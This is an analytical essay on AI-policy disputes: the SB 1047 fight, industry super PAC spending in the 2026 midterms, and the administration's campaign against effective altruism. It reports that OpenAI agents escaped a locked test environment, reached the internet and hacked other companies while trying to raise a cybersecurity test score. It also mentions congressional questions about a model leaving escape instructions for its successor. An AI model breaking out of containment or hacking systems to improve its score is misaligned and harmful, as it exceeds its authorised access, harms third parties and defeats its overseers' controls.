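OpenAI and Anthropic make the most useful comparison because both were San Francisco companies that sold access to models they kept private, and both already had written safety policies like the ones the bill demanded. OpenAI argued in a letter that the federal government was already dealing with the problem, citing President Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. Anthropic agreed that federal action might be better in theory. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the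 extinction statement, wanted a law because a future president could rescind an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order five months after OpenAI's letter.

The two companies were so alike that size and business model can't explain why they disagreed. Anthropic's ties to effective altruism might explain it, but so might its commercial interest, since it markets itself as the careful company. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the proposed regulation premature, and Anthropic supported the bill only after legislators had accepted many of its amendments. This looks like ordinary bargaining by a company that wanted a law but disliked parts of this one.

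OpenAI supported SB 1047's focus on the safety of the most powerful systems, but wanted federal agencies to handle that issue. It suggested that states deal with bias in hiring and with deepfakes. This position doesn't fit the usual division between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe.

The objectors' place in the industry explains their opposition to the bill much better. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it or see what people do with it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies as well as the original, so Meta could have been held responsible for a version whose safeguards a stranger had removed. EleutherAI, a small non-profit research group, also published models and had the same worry.

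The investors had a weaker case. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that, but the money a company raises isn't what it spends on training one model. By its own count, only about three existing models had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. It compared the threshold to export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. That is a fair objection to a limit on operations alone, but SB 1047 would have exempted a model that was cheap to train, however many operations it took.

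The firm did have something to lose, because start-ups often build on other companies' models. If the Attorney General had got a court to shut down one of those models, or Meta had stopped publishing its own, many of the nearly 100 AI companies in the firm's portfolio could have suffered even if the bill didn't cover them.

Y Combinator presented the same interest as opposition to the largest companies. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote in *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024) that he had gone to Washington to speak for "little tech" because a few huge companies had too much power. He and Andreessen Horowitz portrayed the bill as a way for market leaders to shut out competitors, but Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Y Combinator also organised a letter claiming that developers could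 go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener correctly called this claim "categorically false". The perjury clause, which was later removed, applied to executives who knowingly lied to the state, and Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury has to be wilful.

Beliefs about AI risk are better than commercial interests at explaining who wanted a law at all. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk had all warned about advanced AI before the bill existed. Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI was building models large enough to fall under it, but he may have expected it to hurt his rivals more. The employees who signed the letter supported the bill although several of their employers opposed it. They were a small, self-selected group, but their employers' interests didn't determine their views. LeCun, who worked for Meta, opposed the bill, but he had been calling the warnings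 overblown for years.

Beliefs about AI risk did not fully determine positions on SB 1047. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for a licensing agency, yet his company, OpenAI, opposed the bill, which required no licences.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen Horowitz had a philosophy about technology as well as investments in it. In October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, its co-founder Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,000 words. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, people consider it a manifesto for effective accelerationism.

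Andreessen argues that economic growth makes people better off, and that it comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because population and resources run into limits, he thinks only technology can keep growth going, and that free markets are the best way to produce that technology. He regards AI as a tool for solving almost any problem, including disease. He concludes that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that letting people die for lack of AI that someone prevented "is a form of murder". 404 Media used that line in its headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

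The last step is the weak one, because whether delaying AI leads to more deaths overall depends on how much harm AI might do, and people disagree about that. A medicines regulator who holds back a drug for another trial accepts that some patients will die waiting, because an unsafe drug could kill more. Andreessen doesn't weigh these risks against each other. He treats "existential risk" as one of the names for a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability". His list of enemies included both AI safety and AI ethics, two fields whose researchers hardly read each other's papers.

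Andreessen nevertheless shares many ideas with the people he attacks. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) highlighted his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets, a modest version of Bostrom's calculation about the reachable universe. He invokes Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that each technical advance speeds up the next, which also underlies predictions of a singularity. His argument about murder and the longtermist argument both judge a policy by the lives that might be lost later, although longtermists worry about lives lost through haste and he worries about lives lost through delay. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, approvingly called the manifesto "extropian enthusiasm".

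Andreessen also shares the Extropians' preference for markets over governments. Fortune (2023) called his manifesto a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, disagreed with him about whether the state should have any control over AI. Californian legislators faced the same question when they considered SB 1047.

One partner's manifesto doesn't explain everything his own firm did, let alone the whole industry. In its letter to Wiener, the firm called protecting Californians a "laudable goal" and argued mainly from the costs to start-ups and from constitutional law. It said, for example, that a state may not burden interstate trade more than the local benefits justify.

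### Effective altruism as an accusation

Some opponents of SB 1047 attacked its supporters' ties to effective altruism. When someone posted a list of supporting organisations with such ties, including some that Jaan Tallinn funded, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." The ties did exist. Hendrycks's centre had taken money from Open Philanthropy, and the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. The bill's list of critical harms also closely matches the AI safety field's priorities.

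That fairly describes where the bill came from, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were wrong or the audits useless, and it leaves out supporters with other concerns. One co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic policy, and Lessig is known for his work on internet law and political corruption. Opponents such as Ng and Meta raised objections to the bill's contents that legislators could address. Federal officials took up the accusation against effective altruists again in 2026.

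People in Silicon Valley had already had a version of this argument over OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many people called it an ideological coup because two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The public evidence for that is thin. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, and lawyers who later reviewed the events blamed a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety or the speed of development, though their finding isn't conclusive because OpenAI had hired them. Toner and McCauley may well have cared more about candour because they thought the technology dangerous, but they could not have removed him without the other two directors.

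### The veto

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

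He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave the matter to Washington. He didn't call the danger imaginary or mention effective altruism. His reasons are closest to those of Ng and others who would regulate what people do with AI.

Newsom's complaint about small models isn't a very good reason for a veto. If small models can be dangerous, that is an argument for extending the bill to cover them. Doing so would also have burdened the start-ups whose innovation he said he wanted to protect. His point about how models are used is stronger for everyday harms than for the ones in the bill. A regulator can check a hiring tool where an employer uses it, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the damage is done before anybody can inspect the use. The veto message also mentions that California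 is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but nobody outside his office can tell how much that influenced his decision.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that the California State Senate published.

### From SB 53 to the 2026 elections

Newsom appointed a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, to advise him. In September 2025, after the group had reported, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require independent audits or the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size. The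 lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the threshold did.

By then the companies and their investors had begun to put money into elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

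The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Its rival, Public First, began a few months later. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for an organisation's other work can free its remaining donors' money for campaigning.

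NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave the totals after the November 2026 elections to Congress:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
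| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's law on advanced AI, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. He lost in June, although his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. Sledge calculated from federal filings that the networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. The figure for the race is slightly lower than the total of the rounded figures in the table. Bores said afterwards that the money had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

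Leading the Future's better record comes mostly from its choice of candidates, many of whom were in safe seats and had said little about AI. In the general election the committees largely avoided close races, which received only 5% of their direct spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), relaying more of Sledge's analysis, reported that the group had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, although it reported having $34 million in cash across its network. It had also moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Its largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* noted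 that Brockman had withdrawn from a further $25 million gift in September.

Both networks get most of their money from people who build AI or invest in it, and both promote the technology. They disagree over whether Congress should pass one national set of rules that overrides state laws, a central point of dispute according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. OpenAI had made much the same case for national rules when it opposed SB 1047. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, and in November voters elected him to Congress, where he can vote on whether federal rules replace California's.

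## Autumn 2026: warnings from AI staff and the attack on effective altruism

Opponents of SB 1047, a state bill, had used "effective altruism" as an accusation against its supporters. In September 2026 the Trump administration made the same accusation against the heads of AI companies and their staff. More than a thousand of them had asked for a way to slow AI development, in a summer when AI systems had broken into computers without authorisation.

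### From a break-in to "Americanism, not effective altruism"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training its models. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to prepare. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta admitted that their AI tools had also carried out hacks.

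On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave the first count of signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning work in which AI systems build better AI systems. Notebookcheck stressed that the signatories were not asking companies to switch anything off. They wanted governments to have a way of slowing down before they needed one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies once it was public.

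In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, with a deadline of 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, which needed the agreement of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in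 private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted most of the post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted his estimate for the next decade. He said that present models pose little risk, but that he feared a superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. None of the three men offered an anonymous staff survey, which could check Marks's claim. Still, Hubinger and Marks, both current employees, publicly confirmed what Coxon said he had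 heard in private.

Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He urged the government and the leading American companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

Donald Trump responded two days later by telling Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax," Scribner reported. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduced a post in which Trump instead used "HOAX" for climate change and said that the people who had warned about it had moved on to AI and data centres. He predicted that they would turn out to be working for enemies of American interests. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

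By 15 September the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. A second post followed on 16 September. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, describes an image of Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon and a caption saying that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called effective altruism "defective altruism". Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

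The following week a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. It called the movement alarmist, globalist and sectarian, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), which relies on Axios for its account of the memo. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". In the same week Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage AI's risks alone. On 28 September OpenAI abandoned the release of its latest model because it had seemed too dangerous in testing. The next day Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as legally unenforceable.

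### Why the administration objected

The administration's stated reason was that the United States could lose its lead to China if American companies slowed down because they feared their own systems. That is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone. It is weaker against the employees' letter, whose signatories had asked for an international effort, or against Coxon, who complained that nobody was on track to prevent a global race. To answer them, officials needed to explain why China would refuse an agreement or cheat on one.

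Officials had other reasons too. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, points to the fear that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models serve some military purposes. Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". That complaint fits the feud over military use much better than it fits claims about human extinction.

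Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, gave the most developed argument. He compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote on X that communist parties had claimed special knowledge of where history must go, and that AI safety advocates, as a new vanguard, claim special knowledge of humanity's probable future. He argued that both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrain everybody else for their own good.

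Sankar objects to a small group of people who want to restrict the technology deciding for everyone. Coxon had made a similar objection to the people who build it, calling the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business launching from its internal chat. If a few experts should not impose a slowdown based on their forecasts, it isn't obvious why a few companies should impose the risk based on theirs.

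Much of the language used to attack effective altruism predated the trouble at OpenAI. By November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025) described as a supposed $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. In May 2026 the New York Post claimed that the movement had embedded more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms (reposted by the blog Awesome Capital as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists*, 2026). Counting journalists with some tie to the movement doesn't show whether the tie affected their coverage of AI. That would require comparing their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat.

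*I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, by the activist who writes as DataRepublican, presents the connection to effective altruism as a discovery. In this account, Coxon's post drew an enormous audience, right-wing posters on X wondered whether it was part of a campaign, and the label "effective altruism" kept appearing as they followed the money to groups such as the AI testing organisation METR. They may well have found the connection that way, but Sacks had already been telling people for ten months that such money led to effective altruism.

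The label had also caused trouble within Trump's camp. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter organised by a group called Humans First. They wanted Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. Because effective altruists had helped start the group, some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was a front for rich donors, even though Bannon had signed its letter.

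### Critics on the left

Many critics on the left attacked effective altruists and the administration together. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* described a feud between the movement and a "techno-fascist right", and noted that the two overlap. It argued that rich people took to effective altruism because the philosophy can justify amassing wealth in order to do good, and said that Sam Bankman-Fried had admitted to using it as cover. It also acknowledged that effective altruists with some humility often fund worthy projects. This objection is about power and does not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

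Nathalie Maréchal criticizes the beliefs behind AI hype in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, an essay published by Tech Policy Press on 17 September (Maréchal, 2026). She starts with the stock-market listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. A major part of its pitch to investors was that the industry is close to building AGI or superintelligence. She says this hype rests on a particular set of beliefs that have spread well beyond the fringe. In her view, people now treat some of their conclusions as settled fact, such as the idea that AI is the most transformative technology ever and that society can only adapt, but rarely discuss the stranger beliefs underneath.

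She is right that "we can only adapt" presents a choice as a fact. But public debate in autumn 2026 was also based on events that people could accept whatever their doctrine. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had hacked other companies.

Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, written for a network of researchers on reactionary politics, uses the TESCREAL account directly. She grants that the warnings look like public service but argues that they conceal, in the words of her subtitle, the industrialists' "true reactionary aims". Mathur also uses the acronym, and treats the seven movements as a sequence to explain how the Pentagon came to post about a school of moral philosophy. Wallens's argument fits chief executives, who have companies to protect, better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his job and accused two employers of recklessness.

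Other critics give a different history of the same people. In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's elite to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, and says science fiction and comic books shaped their early views. Her history doesn't include eugenics, and her remedy, public oversight of the companies, doesn't depend on a link to it. If two such different histories lead to the same recommendation, the recommendation probably doesn't depend much on either.

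On 2 November Torres complained that major outlets covering the warnings kept giving a platform to people in the TESCREAL movement, and named Coxon and Nick Bostrom among them. In his post, Coxon wrote about systems that can hack anything and about people dying this decade, and didn't mention posthumans or the distant future. Torres may know of other ties between Coxon and the movement, but if the movement is defined to include everyone who fears superintelligence, belonging to it can't explain why they fear it.

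### The charge of being a cult

Critics on all sides used religious language. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", Maréchal's headline refers to "the Cult of AI", and Torres describes the companies as trying to build a "Digital God". Maréchal and Torres apply this language to belief in superintelligence, which accelerationists share, while conservative writers apply it to the moral doctrine of effective altruists.

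Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* makes the fullest conservative case against effective altruism. It calls the movement a secular cult that puts calculation above family, God, country and truth, and accuses it of recruiting clever students without strong politics. It singles out a 2015 article in which William MacAskill and Amanda Askell, now a philosopher at Anthropic, argued that killing wild predators could reduce animal suffering.

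Dossier also makes a charge of eugenics. Gebru and Torres trace theirs through Julian Huxley and transhumanism, whereas Dossier starts from Peter Singer's view that newborn babies lack the claim to life that self-aware persons have. Dossier interprets this as making mental ability the measure of human worth. Singer does hold this controversial view, but whether it amounts to eugenics is a separate question, since eugenics is about who has children. The view also has no bearing on whether AI can escape control.

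The line about shrimp in the White House memo has a basis in the movement's research. DataRepublican describes a framework from the think tank Rethink Priorities that gives three chickens, or 32 shrimp, the same "moral weight" as one human, and fairly adds that its researchers do not claim to be setting absolute ratios of worth. Since fishing and farming kill hundreds of billions of shrimp, even a tiny weight per animal produces a very large total. Many people will find this reasoning absurd, which is a reasonable objection to giving effective altruists control of a charity budget but a weak reason to disbelieve a report about a hacked company.

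| Critic | What the critic blames | Use of TESCREAL | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, Hegseth, Michael and Sacks | An ideology that would hand China the lead | They name only effective altruism | Fast development without an imposed slowdown |
| Sankar | A self-appointed vanguard of experts | He also names only effective altruism | No restraint of the many by an enlightened few |
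| Maréchal | Beliefs about AGI that people mistake for fact | She describes a similar set of beliefs | Public scrutiny before staking the economy and democracy on them |
| Wallens | Industrialists with reactionary aims | She uses it to explain the warnings | Suspicion of the people who issue warnings |
| Lepore | An elite that would replace democracy with automation | She looks to the technocracy movement | Public oversight of the companies |
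| Torres | A movement that wants posthuman successors | Torres co-invented it | Better-informed journalists, and influence on new members of Congress |

Officials used only one of the seven parts of the TESCREAL acronym, effective altruism. The full list would have been awkward for them because the accelerationist Marc Andreessen had once applied the TESCREAL label to himself. Torres aims to show that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down share intellectual origins. That argument was not useful to the administration, which was speeding AI up.

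### How effective altruists replied

Singer replied in a column that appeared in Spanish as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could be against effectiveness. He defended the movement by pointing to its results. The charity evaluator GiveWell says donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends, and estimates that the money will save more than 340,000 lives, at about $7,600 a life.

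This is a good answer to anyone who calls the movement useless or sinister, but it doesn't address the argument about China. Singer also grants that some members think losing all future generations would outweigh any short-term concern. He says this is the view that angered the administration, and Torres attacks it too. Singer's strongest evidence is about malaria and poverty, and few of these critics disagree with him there.

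Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was milder. He told AFP in November that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement could explain itself better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because people were now curious. Other members denied that the movement is a disciplined organisation. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, said it has no leader, which he thought was good even though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

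Effective altruism's lack of a leader makes a central plot harder to run, but a few donors can still shape a field without giving orders. The movement's boundaries are hard to draw, and Anthropic is a good example. AFP calls Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance. Scribner notes that neither he nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading proponents, who now works at the company.

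On 1 October The Economist partly defended effective altruism in an editorial, republished by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It said critics found it easier to attack effective altruists than their arguments, credited the movement with predicting AI's rapid progress, and said many recent incidents resembled scenarios that effective altruists had blogged about years earlier. But it also called the movement dangerous, arguing that effective altruists had helped start OpenAI and Anthropic to put people who understood the risks in charge, and that the resulting competition had probably sped up the technology. If so, the administration was attacking a movement that had done much to create the industry the administration wanted to protect.

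### Whether the alarm needed an ideology

The simplest reply to all the critics is that people became alarmed because alarming things happened. Altman is the best example, because he runs the company that had the most to lose from a slowdown and was a leading advocate of fast development, yet he began to talk about pacing after his company's AI agents hacked other firms. Coxon called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot and said it had made agreements between American companies more likely.

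The incident can't explain everything, though. Hubinger said present models pose little risk, so his estimate of more than 10% rests on a forecast about systems that improve themselves. The employees' letter is also about AI that automates AI research. Near the start, it cites the companies' belief that they could be close to that point, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Collecting more than 1,100 names at rival companies within a week of OpenAI's disclosure would be fast, so the organisers may well have started earlier. In that case, the break-in helped the letter get attention but didn't cause it.

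Some people in the movement claim more credit for it than this reply allows. At a conference for effective altruists in New York, the geneticist Nadav Brandes told AFP that without the pioneers of AI safety nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. That may be too strong, since Alan Turing was warning about machines in the 1950s. But it is plausible that, because of the movement, thousands of people already had an explanation when agents broke out of a test. The movement's opponents also had an explanation, which Sacks had been giving since 2025.

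A rough way to separate the two causes would be to compare how far estimates of the danger moved between June and August 2026 among engineers who had taken part in the movement and among engineers who never had. If both groups' estimates moved by similar amounts, the incident was the main cause. If only the participants' estimates moved, the story they already knew mattered more.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messaging could be marketing as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. A company about to list its shares might like investors to think its product is very powerful, but it would be unlikely to make that case through a departing employee who said the company was not acting responsibly.

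### The Stanford Review's claim of coordination

The Stanford Review, a student publication at Stanford University, published the fullest version of the conspiracy charge. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. It sets out a chain of events from July to September and links the people involved in each to the movement through jobs, donations, forum accounts and personal relationships.

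The whole chain of events can't have been "premeditated", because it began with an accident that OpenAI itself disclosed. At most, people planned how to use the accident. To show that the groups involved shared a plan, the Review would need evidence that they knew of one another's moves in advance or divided up the work. Shared funding is much easier to find, but it is much weaker evidence of a shared plan.

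Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that cited the incident. The same day Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic was among the largest contributors to both men's campaigns. The donations are a fair reason to ask whether the company influenced the bills, but the Review cites no draft, meeting or message showing that it did. Obernolte's amendments also imply that an earlier version of his bill was written before the break-in became public.

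Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". This was coordination, but it was public, as it is for most open letters. The ties the Review cites vary in strength. Encode takes money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future of Life Institute. Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley was a director. The Review also describes the letter as a call to slow development down, but the signatories asked for the tools to do so.

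None of this explains why the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, since the non-profits that draft a letter and collect names can't make senior people at competing companies agree with it.

On 26 August METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the break-in. The ties to effective altruism are closest in this investigation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society in 2015, and Redwood's large donors include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, used to work at Coefficient Giving. Her husband, Paul Christiano, founded the organisation from which METR grew and once shared a house with Dario Amodei.

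The last tie is a stronger reason for concern than the Review makes it seem. Investigators with friends at Anthropic were examining Anthropic's main rival, and readers are entitled to know that. But the Review doesn't dispute any finding in the 91 pages, and its own argument treats the break-in as fact. It spends more words on whom Redwood's founder used to date. To test for bias, someone without these ties could go through OpenAI's records and see whether they reach the same findings.

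The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted his message within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, who had earlier defended SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Another belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team.

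This is the Review's best evidence. The interview proves that Coxon arranged his publicity in advance, and the quick reposts suggest that a few advocates knew the post was coming, though they could also have found the post by reading the interview. Neither is unusual for someone who leaves a powerful company and wants to be heard. They would be evidence of the larger plan if the same people had also timed the METR report or Amodei's essay, but the Review gives no evidence that they did.

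The Review says that Amodei published his essay only once congressional activity, dissent among researchers, the investigation and media attention were "all in place". This order of events is weak evidence of planning, because any event can look like the goal of whatever came before it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay quickly, perhaps because they had seen it early. But Altman had been talking about pacing since July, so he did not need September's events to prompt him.

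The Review traces four organisations, Guidelight, Encode, METR and Redwood, to the movement's donors or members. These ties would be strong evidence of a plan if they were rare among organisations able to do such work. If, hypothetically, 80% of those organisations had similar ties, four picked without any plan would all have them about 41% of the time, and finding ties in all four would raise the odds of a plan by a factor of only about 2.4. If 20% had them, the same finding would raise the odds more than 600 times. The Review doesn't estimate the share, but published grant records suggest it is high, since a few donors supply much of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

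The participants also disagreed with each other, which a joint plan would have to explain. Coxon said publicly that Anthropic wasn't behaving responsibly. In the same month as the employees' letter, the big companies published a joint statement in favour of openly released models, which Willison noted Anthropic didn't sign. The Review itself concedes that the recommendations could very well reduce existential risk, and its ending raises the question of the movement's "ultimate motives" without proposing any.

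The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* makes a narrower claim with firmer evidence. It quotes job advertisements in which the Centre for Effective Altruism sought paid organisers who could build rapport with 18-year-olds and choose the framing most likely to attract them. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues had described the same route from campus group to AI company more neutrally two years earlier. The advertisements show how the movement recruits, which helps explain why so many people in AI safety know one another, but they don't show that anybody told those recruits what to say in September 2026.

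### What the label did to policy and the press

The attack on effective altruism has not clearly changed any policy. Long before the Pentagon's posts, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order and Sacks was campaigning against tougher regulation. Forlini interprets the attack as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to new laws, and reports worries that the attack could break up the agreement forming between the parties. This account of the purpose is plausible, but no vote or abandoned bill yet shows that the attack worked.

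The September accord is mixed evidence of the campaign's influence. Anthropic signed it with the president two weeks after officials had called the company's supposed ideology dystopian, so the label evidently didn't stop him from dealing with the company. The accord has no legal force, but an administration opposed to regulation would have wanted that with or without the label. The campaign didn't visibly calm the public either. Forlini cites a poll taken after it began in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, though a single poll can't show whether or how the attacks changed that number.

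Effective altruism may have gained support. Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up", and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in October. He has an incentive to say so, and conference attendance is a poor measure of the movement's standing with legislators. It would be more useful to watch how effective altruists fare when they apply for government jobs, because a White House memo against the movement could affect them directly.

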